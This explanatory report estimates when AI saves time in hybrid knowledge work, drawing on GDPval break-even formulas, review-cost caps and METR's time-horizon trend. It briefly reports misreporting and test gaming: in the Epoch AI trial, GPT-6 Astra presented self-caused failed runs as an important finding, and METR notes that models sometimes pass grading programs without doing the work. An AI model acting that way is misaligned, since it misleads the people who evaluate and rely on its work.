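# Forecasting when AI becomes useful in hybrid human-AI knowledge work

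## What counts as AI being useful in hybrid work?

Knowledge work is work whose product is information, such as analysis, writing, code, design or advice. Scholars have never agreed on its exact limits, but most include the work of accountants, lawyers, engineers, architects and researchers. Many of these people now use AI models for some of their work. These models are programs trained on large amounts of text and other data to carry out written requests. In hybrid work, AI produces some or all of the output and a person directs, checks or corrects it. AI becomes useful in hybrid work when this arrangement starts to save time or money, or to improve results, compared with a person working without AI. This happens before AI can do the same work alone, and at different times for different tasks and occupations.

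An analyst at a supermarket chain writes a monthly report on why sales rose or fell. In the hybrid version, she gives an AI model the sales figures and last month's report and asks for a draft. Minutes later she has eight pages with charts. She checks the numbers against her spreadsheet, deletes a passage that blames the weather for a change she knows came from a large store closing for repairs, and rewrites the summary because her director dislikes long ones. The AI wrote most of the draft, but whether it helped depends on how long the rest of the work took her and how good the final report was.

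An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a browser or a file system, that takes many steps towards a goal without a fresh instruction for each. For example, an agent might open a spreadsheet, query a sales database and redraw a chart that came out badly. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks produce a success rate, the share of attempts at a kind of task that meet the required standard.

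A success rate depends on the standard used to grade the work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade AI responses to more than 6,000 kinds of workplace task on a scale from 1 to 9. A response that scores 7 meets the minimum requirements without edits, an 8 matches an average worker and a 9 beats one. Across 41 models, the newest of them from 2025, 60% of responses scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9. Scores of 4 to 6 mean "useful with edits", which is roughly what the analyst got. Mertens and colleagues were studying automation, so they counted these responses as failures. That is too strict for hybrid work, but counting them all as gains would be too generous, because the scale does not measure how long the edits take.

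The AI tools of December 2026 can do much more than the chatbots of 2024. Leading models can finish tasks that would take a human expert about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reported on an update by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. They do worse on work that depends on judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

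### Ways of being useful

AI might save the analyst hours each month, lower the cost of the report, improve it, or let her produce something she would otherwise never have attempted. These benefits can conflict.

The trade-off between quality and the money and time it takes is the easiest to quantify, and it often makes the most capable model on the market the wrong one to use. Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, came top of an index of model performance from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reported that it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. For an analyst on $60 an hour (a wage picked for illustration), that is the price of about 27 minutes of her own time, which is worth paying if the draft saves her half a day but not if she only wanted a two-paragraph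 email. And 45 minutes is too long for a director who needs the answer in ten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, noted that users can pay double to run the model 2.5 times faster, but that for most everyday purposes it is not appreciably better than a lesser model from the same company. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, wrote that many tasks already cannot justify paying for it.

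Improving quality can also take more of the worker's own time. Suppose the analyst writes the report herself and then asks AI to look for mistakes. She finishes an hour later than she used to, but the report is better. Whether a researcher records a gain or a loss depends on whether he measures the report's quality or her time. If she instead passes on an AI draft without checking it, she spends less time, but the director spends more because he has to find the errors.

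AI can also be useful by producing work that would not otherwise exist. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list, which Mollick thought would have taken months of human work. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game. Mollick had to point out each fault, and the AI then fixed it in minutes. With some supervision, he got something he would presumably never have spent months making, so a measure of hours saved would miss its value entirely.

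### Four dates

People who disagree about when AI becomes useful are often thinking of different events, which can lie years apart.

The earliest date is when AI can sometimes do the task. For the analyst, this is the first month in which a model, on a good attempt, writes a report she would sign. Benchmarks are best at detecting this date because they need only a task, an attempt and a grade. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval shortly after the benchmark came out.

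A later date is when using AI saves effort even after checking. If the analyst needs ten hours unaided, but her instructions, checks and repairs take eleven, the tool adds an hour to her work, however well it writes. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had this problem in February 2026 with a task much like hers. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 the results of a forecasting survey and asked for an article about them. The first draft lacked graphs and left out some of the survey's questions. He sent back around forty comments over two rounds, and the next versions fixed some problems but introduced others. The article was readable, but he ended up feeling that he would do better to rewrite it from scratch.

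By October the models were better and the verdict was more mixed. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, and graded the output by the standards it sets for employees. The two leaders met 65% of the requirements on average, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, wrote that a human who had submitted any of that work would have had it sent back. Some of the faults were of a kind that a hurried reviewer might miss. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs could return no answer, and then presented those failures as an important finding. One basic charting task, on the other hand, had become so easy for the best model that the team dropped it from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. The supermarket analyst may be in the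 same position, with the charts already worth delegating and the explanation of the sales figures still in doubt. The test leaves that doubt open, since the researchers asked whether they could hand a task over completely, and a draft that meets 65% of the requirements might or might not be quicker to repair than to replace. A November round that included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ended the same way: no model met the employee standard, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

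A tool that saves our analyst time may not yet save time for analysts in general, because most of them would have to use it, and use it well. An analyst at another chain may have sales data in five systems that no AI has permission to open. A third may paste in the figures and trust whatever comes back, and the work may take longer if someone else has to correct his mistakes. Ho guessed that he used AI more than 99% of people do, but he knew of others who used it far more heavily and might get better results from the same models. Mertens and colleagues put all the information a model needed into the request, and they warn that gathering that information in a real workplace can be difficult, expensive or restricted by regulation. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* reports that Neil Thompson, one of Mertens's colleagues on the study, calls this the "last mile" and considers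 it "a big deal".

The last date is when the gain appears in company or national statistics. If the analyst saves four hours a month and spends them on a more careful report, the chain sells no more groceries that month and its accounts don't change. The gain becomes visible only if she takes on other work that somebody pays for, if the company needs fewer analysts, or if the better report leads to better decisions. Krass cites a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, in which eight in ten senior executives said that AI had had no impact on employment or productivity in their organisations. Executives' impressions are an imprecise measure, but even a perfectly accurate survey with that result would be compatible with AI that matches experts on a benchmark and saves many workers an hour a day.

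The different kinds of usefulness need not come in the same order everywhere. A company that reorganises around AI may see the gain in its accounts long before most people in the occupation have learned to use the tool. For any single task, though, AI has to be able to do some of the work before it can save effort. A forecast that gives a year without specifying the event is hard to test.

### Tasks, hours and occupations

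An occupation is made up of many tasks, and AI may become useful for each of them in a different year. An analyst writes the sales report, but also finds out what the director wants, persuades store managers to send their figures on time, and attends the meeting where someone disputes the conclusions. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of jobs, or about 18.5 tasks per occupation.

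It is also hard to guess which will come first. Ho's simplest chore was moving a finished article from a word processor to a newsletter site, which takes a person about two mostly tedious hours. The agent he used in February copied the main text but made up the footnotes. When AI does take over part of a job, the rest expands or changes. Ho gives the example of Epoch AI's podcast. If a model wrote better interview questions than the staff do, the scarce skill would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

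The phrase "most knowledge work" is therefore ambiguous. Suppose AI helps the analyst with ten of her eighteen tasks, which together take twelve hours of a forty-hour week. AI is then useful for most of her tasks but only 30% of her time. If it instead helps only with data analysis and report writing, which take twenty-five hours, it is useful for most of her time but only two of her tasks. Counting occupations requires deciding how much of a job AI must improve before the occupation counts. It also gives small occupations the same weight as large ones. Ho put the number of software engineering jobs in the United States at around 1.7 million and the number of writing jobs at around 350,000, so AI that helped every programmer and no writer would help half of these two occupations but more than four fifths of the people in them.

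The results also depend on which tasks the researchers started with. Mertens and colleagues used an AI model to screen O*NET's tasks and kept those where AI seemed likely to save at least 10% of the time, so their 60% is a share of tasks that already looked promising. For their benchmark, Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, finance and law, and deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. These choices suit the studies' purposes, but neither figure can be read as a share of all knowledge work.

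None of these counts gives the date at which AI could replace workers outright. For that, a model would have to handle every task in a job, including those that depend on dealing with other people, and do each so dependably that nobody needs to check its work. That takes a much higher success rate than producing a helpful first draft. Many published forecasts concern that later date, but some tasks may never be fully automated because of the cost. Li and colleagues modelled a firm that can buy as much accuracy as it likes, and found that each further step towards perfection costs more than the last, so it is often cheapest to stop short of perfection and keep a person for the rest of the work. They fitted the model to computer vision, where the data on costs are good, and expect language models to behave similarly. If they are right, hybrid work could be permanent for many tasks, even ones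 that AI is technically able to do alone.

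## How often must AI succeed before using it saves time?

Suppose the supermarket analyst takes ten hours to write a report unaided, and three hours to brief the AI and check its draft. A usable draft saves her seven hours, but a useless one adds three because she then has to write the report anyway. The break-even success rate is the rate at which these gains and losses cancel out. For her it is 30%, the three hours of briefing and checking divided by the ten hours of unaided work. At that rate, she spends thirty hours on briefing and checking for every ten reports, and the three usable drafts spare her thirty hours of writing.

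People who disagree about how good AI must be before it helps mostly disagree about what belongs in that fraction. Two published models are a good starting point, one built on an invented translation firm and the other on data from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark.

### A translated book

Andre Infante, a software engineer, describes the translation firm in *When Will AI Transform the Economy?*. A human translator takes 300 hours to translate a typical book of 5,000 sentences, which costs $18,000 at $60 an hour. Machine translation costs almost nothing, but checking it against the original takes a translator 100 hours ($6,000) even if every sentence is right, and she then has to redo any that are wrong. The firm can also publish the machine translation unchecked, in which case Infante assumes that each bad sentence costs it $50 in lost future business, a figure he admits is arbitrary.

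Infante presents his results as charts without a formula, but a simple reconstruction comes close to them. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, meaning the share of sentences it gets right. The costs per book are then:

- human alone: $18,000
- hybrid work: $6,000 + $18,000 × (1 − *a*)
- machine alone: $250,000 × (1 − *a*)

| Accuracy | Human alone | Hybrid work | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $18,000 | $24,000 | $250,000 |
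| 33.3% | $18,000 | $18,000 | $167,000 |
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $7,800 | $25,000 |
| 97.4% | $18,000 | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| 99% | $18,000 | $6,200 | $2,500 |

Hybrid work costs less than using a human alone once the AI's accuracy passes 33%, which brings the retranslation bill below $12,000. Publishing the AI's translation unread becomes better than hybrid work at about 97% accuracy, when the book contains fewer than 130 bad sentences. Between these two levels, the firm saves money by using AI but still needs translators.

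Infante's own figures differ slightly from the reconstruction's. His savings start at a little over 35% accuracy and reach roughly 20% of costs at 50% accuracy, where the reconstruction gives 17%. His version must include some detail that the reconstruction lacks. A higher review cost alone can't explain the difference, because it would raise the accuracy at which savings start but reduce the saving at 50%. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

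The cost of a published mistake does not affect the lower threshold, because Infante's translator catches every mistake, but it strongly affects the upper one. If each bad sentence costs $500, the firm should keep checking until accuracy reaches 99.8%. If each costs $5, the firm should never check, and should publish the raw output once accuracy passes 28%. So the date when AI starts to help this firm depends mainly on how long checking takes, while the date when the firm can do without translators depends heavily on how much mistakes cost.

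### OpenAI's version

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, did a similar calculation for 220 tasks from the benchmark. The professionals who wrote the tasks estimated how long each one takes, and other experts checked the estimates. The average was 404 minutes. For review time, the researchers used the time that graders spent when they first judged the outputs for a task, which averaged 109 minutes. They then imagined a professional who tries the AI once, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if she is dissatisfied:

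expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the review time and *H* is the time the professional needs unaided. The paper defines *w*, the win rate, as the share of blind comparisons in which an expert rates the model's output above a professional's. Using AI saves time if the total is less than *H*, which means:

*w* > (*M* + *R*) / *H*

The models in the paper needed only a few minutes, so the break-even win rate was about equal to the review time divided by the time a person took to do the task (109/404, or 27%). Measured in money, it was about 24%, because review cost an average of $86 and the task $361.

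These were the results in 2025, as multiples of the unaided professional's speed:

| Model | Win rate | Model's time only | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

A professional who tried GPT-4o on every task would have spent an extra hour per task on average, while with GPT-5 she would have saved about 44 minutes. GPT-5 produced its output 90 times as fast as a person, but reviewing its drafts and redoing the ones that failed took up nearly all the time this saved.

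In the last column, the professional keeps asking for new drafts until she gets one she can use, which takes (*M* + *R*)/*w* on average. The break-even rate is still 27%, because each new attempt takes as long as the first and is assumed to have the same chance of success. Retrying increases the time saved when the win rate is above 27% and the time lost when it is below, which is why GPT-4o's figure is 0.46x. Patwardhan and colleagues think this calculation understates the time models save, since a real user would improve her instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. But it also overstates the savings by assuming that a model is as likely to succeed on a task it has just failed as on any other. A model with a 39% win rate may nearly always win on some tasks and never on others, and retrying won't help with the second group.

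Averaging also distorts the estimate for a single try. Win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The model therefore succeeded most often where success saves the least time, so multiplying the average win rate by the average task length overstates the saving.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 won outright in 49.8% of comparisons and won or tied in 70.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). Ties ought to count here, because a draft as good as the professional's own saves her from writing it. With the old averages for *R* and *H*, and ignoring the time the model takes, the formula gives a speed of 1.3x counting only outright wins and 1.8x counting ties as well. But the model's time is now harder to ignore, because OpenAI put GPT-5.2 at more than 11 times expert speed, which could mean up to 37 minutes on an average task, compared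 with four or five for GPT-5. If the professional waits the full 37 minutes, the speeds fall to about 1.2x and 1.5x. If she works on something else in the meantime, she loses little time.

By April 2026, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time on GDPval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). At that rate, the professional would be about 2.4 times as fast, again ignoring the wait. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, so the calculation can't be extended to that model.

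### The cap set by review time

Even if a model wins every comparison and takes no time, the professional still spends 109 minutes checking the draft, so she works at most 404/109, or 3.7, times as fast as before. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, includes GPT-5's few minutes of working time and gets 3.56. Infante's translator can work at most 3 times as fast, because checking a book still takes her 100 hours.

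Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can be split between them, so the rest limits the total speedup. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI agents, treating the work that needs human thought as the part that can't be split. It also mentions getting round the limit by using agents to take on more routine work in the same hours. A company that did this would produce more even if no individual task got much faster.

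The cap of 3.7 assumes that a review takes 109 minutes, which may be too long or too short. GDPval's graders had to read an unfamiliar request, look through its reference files and rank two or more pieces of work. A professional checking a draft of her own task may need less time, because she already knows what the task requires and has only one draft to read. But she is also responsible for the result, while the graders only had to decide which output was better. Tracing every figure in a financial model could easily take her more than 109 minutes. Halving the review time would double the cap to 7.4 and cut the break-even win rate to 13%.

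Drafts that are easier to check would raise the cap. An analyst can verify a number in seconds if the draft links it to the right spreadsheet cell, and a programmer can run tests instead of reading every line. In Lijo's mathematical model, faster checking reduces both the time spent and the number of missed errors, whereas a more accurate AI mostly reduces the time. Expertise also helps, because someone who knows a field well can recognize a faulty draft faster.

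The other approach is to review fewer drafts. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes one way to do this. Experts first grade the AI's output on pilot tasks, and the organisation uses these grades to set the threshold for an automatic check. Outputs that pass the check are then released without human review, and people do the tasks on which the AI never passes. If half of GDPval's outputs could be released this way, average review time would halve and the cap would again be 7.4. The pilot grading also takes expert time, so the method suits tasks that recur often enough to save more time than the grading takes.

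### Reviewers who miss errors

Both models assume that the reviewer notices every flaw. To relax this, let *d* be the probability that she spots a bad draft, and *c* the time that someone will eventually spend on the consequences if she doesn't. The expected time becomes:

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × (*d* × *H* + (1 − *d*) × *c*)

With GDPval's averages and a reviewer who catches four in five bad drafts, the break-even win rate rises from 27% to 39% if a missed flaw wastes twice as much time as the original task takes. If it wastes ten times as much, the rate is 74%. If missed flaws waste no time, the rate drops to 9%, because a reviewer doesn't spend time fixing problems they overlook. Anyone who times only the reviewer is in effect assuming that missed flaws waste no time.

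Lijo illustrates the danger of not checking AI output with two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, accepts it without checking and finishes in six. The second analyst looks far more productive, but that brief still contains the two wrong figures, which will cause problems when somebody uses them.

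Lijo therefore proposes reporting how much time a missed error would have to waste to cancel out the time saved by using AI. He calculates this for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants using GPT-4 finished 6.8 minutes sooner than those without it, but 70.6% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without it. Dividing 6.8 minutes by the extra 13.9 percentage points of wrong answers gives 49 minutes. A second group, which also received an overview of how to prompt the model, was faster still but wrong more often, and the same calculation gives 47 minutes. Using GPT-4 on this task therefore saved time overall only if a client could discover and undo a wrong answer in well under an hour, which Lijo doubts.

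Small differences in a reviewer's skill at catching errors can reverse the decision to use AI. Suppose a model has a 70% win rate and each missed flaw costs ten times as much as the task. With GDPval's averages, a reviewer who catches 85% of bad drafts should use the model, but one who catches 80% should not. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove that such reversals occur under fairly general conditions. They also point out that an employee who bears only part of the loss from a mistake may do best by delegating more and checking less than her employer would want, even when she judges the AI's accuracy correctly.

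A missing section or a badly formatted slide takes seconds to notice, but a wrong number might not be noticed at all. In a later version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted graders' reasons for preferring the human's work. GPT-5 left out required content in 5.4% of all its outputs and broke the formatting in 5.1%. Graders complained of factual errors in 2.2%, which includes only the errors they found.

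Reviewers may also check too little because they overestimate the AI. Lijo tested this with an AI model reviewing financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. No wrong figure got through when he told the model the true rate, but when he told it the rate was 3%, it skipped checking in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. The experiment tested only AI review, though a busy person could plausibly do the same.

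### Repairs, instructions and the human alternative

Although missed errors make AI look worse than the simple formula does, the possibility of repairing drafts makes it look better. GDPval's formula assumes the professional throws away any draft that loses to a human's and starts again, but few people would do that with a report that needs one chart corrected. Suppose that fixing a failed draft takes half as long as doing the task from scratch. GPT-5's speedup with one try then rises from 1.12x to 1.7x, and even GPT-4o saves time, with a speedup of 1.4x. If repairs take less than 73% as long as starting again, on average, the break-even win rate is zero, because the draft saves time even if it always needs work. Lijo concludes that GDPval's data only narrow GPT-5's speedup to between 1.12x and 3.56x, depending on how long repairs take.

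Many of the failures were mild. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to look at the GPT-5 outputs that had lost. About 29% of the new ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", roughly half were "acceptable but subpar", and 23% favored the model's version, contrary to the first grader. If every output not rated "bad" or "catastrophic" were usable as it stood, GPT-5's success rate would be about 82% instead of 39%, and its speed would be 2.2x. But part of that gain would come from accepting worse work than the professional's own, so it is not purely a time saving.

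Even a winning draft may need more work. One GDPval judge said a GPT-5.2 output looked like the work of a professional company, but added that "we still have some minor errors to correct". Fixing a draft can also take longer than starting over, as Anson Ho suspected was the case with his AI-written article.

A person can also give AI only some of the steps, which avoids having to either accept or redo a whole draft. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people who used AI to automate their work were 17.7% slower than people without AI, largely because they spent time reviewing and debugging. People who used AI as an aid within their usual way of working were 24.3% faster. The workers chose their own tools, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that handing over a whole task, as the GDPval formula assumes, may be one of the less efficient ways to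 use AI.

The formula also leaves out the time it takes to write the instructions. GDPval's tasks come with a full description and all the necessary files, which somebody had to prepare. If preparing them takes half an hour, the break-even win rate rises from 27% to 34%, and if it takes an hour, to 42%. Less detailed instructions take less time to write but lower the success rate. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find particular data. Work that repeats needs less preparation time per task. An hour spent on instructions for a monthly report amounts to five minutes per report over a year, if the instructions don't need changing.

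Ethan Mollick's *Management as AI superpower*, on his site One Useful Thing, includes the time spent on instructions. For a seven-hour task with a 72% chance of success and an hour of evaluation, Mollick estimates an average saving of three hours. The GDPval formula gives four hours if the time for instructions is left out. Prompting and waiting would explain the difference if they take about an hour, but he doesn't give a figure for them.

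The calculations so far assume that the unaided professional makes no mistakes and that nobody checks her work. Neither assumption is realistic, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out both her mistakes and the checking. If a colleague would normally spend 109 minutes reviewing her work, and reviewing the AI's draft can replace that check, the break-even win rate falls to 21% and the cap rises to 4.7. The comparison should also count people's own mistakes. In the consulting experiment, 15.5% of those working without AI got the answer wrong, which is why Lijo counted only the additional errors against GPT-4. Infante assumes that his translator makes no mistakes, which biases his comparison in favour of people.

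### Rare disasters and unchecked work

Average costs can be misleading when a few mistakes are extremely expensive. The experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing outputs labelled about 3% of them, or just under 2% of all outputs, catastrophic for mistakes such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. If a reviewer overlooks one in five of these, about one task in 270 goes out with a catastrophic mistake. On the paper's cost figures, using GPT-5 saves around $15,000 over 270 tasks, so one catastrophic mistake costing more than that would wipe out the savings, unless people working alone make such mistakes as often. The risk is probably tolerable for a slide deck but may not be for a medical diagnosis or a large contract.

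Missed errors can also slow down a whole team even when the average time per task stays the same or falls. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which most AI-assisted tasks finish quickly, but some errors get through review and require long rework later. This rework occupies people who are needed for other tasks, so the queue can get longer.

The time lost to a mistake also determines when a person can stop checking. In GDPval's terms, skipping the review saves *R* minutes on every task, but each bad output then wastes *c* minutes instead of *H*. Skipping the review saves time overall when the failure rate is below *R*/(*c* − *H*). If a mistake wastes ten times as long as doing the task by hand, the AI must succeed about 97% of the time, close to the figure for Infante's book. If a mistake wastes a hundred times as long, the AI must succeed 99.7% of the time.

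These formulas assume that a reviewer checks a draft fully or not at all, but a reviewer can also check partially. Lijo models checking as a search in which each extra minute has some chance of finding any error present. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and letting it through loses 600 minutes. Checking is worthwhile as long as more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that level, a reviewer who knows the AI's error rate spends less time checking as the AI improves, saving about 11 minutes for each tenfold drop in the error rate. The share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same, because the reviewer uses the improvement to save time. In this model, the cap on speed rises gradually as AI improves, well before review stops altogether.

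The reviewer needs to know the error rate, and measuring it takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, she would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors. A company that produces thousands of similar documents can do that, but the supermarket analyst writes only twelve reports a year, which is too few.

### Is AI useful from a success rate of about 50%?

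Infante's rule of thumb is that AI becomes economically valuable in a field at around 50% accuracy. METR measures the length of tasks that models complete half the time, so if the rule is right, forecasters can use that measurement directly to tell which tasks AI has become useful for.

For long tasks whose output is fairly quick to check, a 50% success rate is a cautious threshold. Both basic models break even at about a third or below, and with GDPval's averages, spending an hour on instructions raises the threshold to no more than 42%. But the savings at 50% are modest, at 17% of the cost in the reconstruction of Infante's example and 23% of the time on GDPval's averages before counting instructions. A reviewer who is somewhat slower or more careless than assumed could eliminate these savings.

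The rule works badly for short tasks. Mollick gives the example of a one-hour task whose output takes half an hour to check. The break-even rate is 50% if writing the instructions takes no time, and spending ten minutes on them raises it to 67%. The rule also fails where errors are serious and easy to miss, as in the calculation that gave 74%.

Infante's 50% also measures something different from METR's. His is a share of sentences, each of which a translator can fix separately, while METR's is a share of whole tasks. These rates can differ greatly. A machine that got 99.9% of sentences right, with errors scattered at random, would produce a flawless 5,000-sentence book less than 1% of the time, so it would look useless if whole books were marked pass or fail. It would still cut the translator's work by about two thirds. AI that fails most whole tasks can therefore be very useful if its failures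 are small and easy to locate. If each failure means starting again, the user needs a success rate much closer to the simple break-even rate.

People can also choose which tasks to use AI for. If a model succeeds on half the tasks of one kind and none of another, and a professional does equal numbers of both, its overall success rate is 25%. That is just below GDPval's break-even point, so using it for all her work would waste a little time. Using it only for the first kind would save her about an hour and a half per task. But she has to know which kind each task is, and Mollick warns that people often can't tell in advance when the work is complex.

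A 50% success rate is a reasonable first guess at the threshold for work that takes several hours, can be checked in less than half that time, and does little damage when it is wrong. It is unsound as a single threshold for all knowledge work. A better estimate for any particular job is the time needed for instructions and review divided by the time the task takes unaided. The threshold should be higher where mistakes do serious damage and lower where drafts are easy to repair.

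## What does the trend in software tasks predict?

AI starts to help with a task once its success rate passes the break-even level. To predict when that will happen, a forecaster also needs to know how fast success rates are rising. The best-known measure of this is METR's 50% time horizon, which mainly covers software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it and defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model's predicted success rate is 50%. METR has tracked it ever since, and forecasters extend the trend to guess when AI will manage tasks that take a person a month or a year.

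### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can grade, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The January 2026 set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours.

METR then pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. About four people attempt a typical task. METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than they would an ordinary average. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

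Each model attempts each task several times as an agent, and each attempt passes or fails. A model can sometimes satisfy the grading program without doing the work, so software and staff look for suspicious passes.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Alexander Barry gives the formula in an analysis for METR (2026):

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

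This simplifies to *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR fits *h* and β to the model's passes and failures.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over an hour. These values imply a β of about 0.6. The formula predicts that the model will succeed at 82% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

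To get a trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line to the points. A straight line on that chart means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the line's slope gives the doubling time.

### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

The 12 hours are a person's working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

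A model with a 12-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of completing every 12-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. By the same logic, our supermarket analyst's twelve monthly reports are twelve ten-hour tasks. A long task in METR's sense is more like fixing a complicated program in which each repair exposes a new fault.

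The person who takes 12 hours is also new to the project, like a contractor or a recent hire. Someone who already knew the code might finish much faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. Nathan Witkin complains in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. A horizon measured on software tasks can't support that conclusion without much more evidence.

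### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run rate stayed the same, but recent progress looked faster:

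| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of this acceleration came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones. But models also improved faster after 2024 on the old tasks, so the choice of tasks can't fully explain the acceleration.

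The horizons themselves were much less certain than the trend:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

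The last interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). It is so wide because the model passed most of the tasks, leaving too few hard ones to show where it would start to fail. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR dealt with this in November by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The working-week figure mentioned earlier comes from this update and applies to recent models including GPT-6 Astra. According to Faisal, the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the rate in the 2025 paper. Newsroom America attributed a four-month doubling time to the original chart, but that figure is close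 to METR's later estimate for models since 2023.

A working week, or 40 hours, is a round figure for a quantity that METR has never measured precisely. Its uncertainty intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, which here would give a range of 20 to 80 hours. The intervals have been wider for models near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

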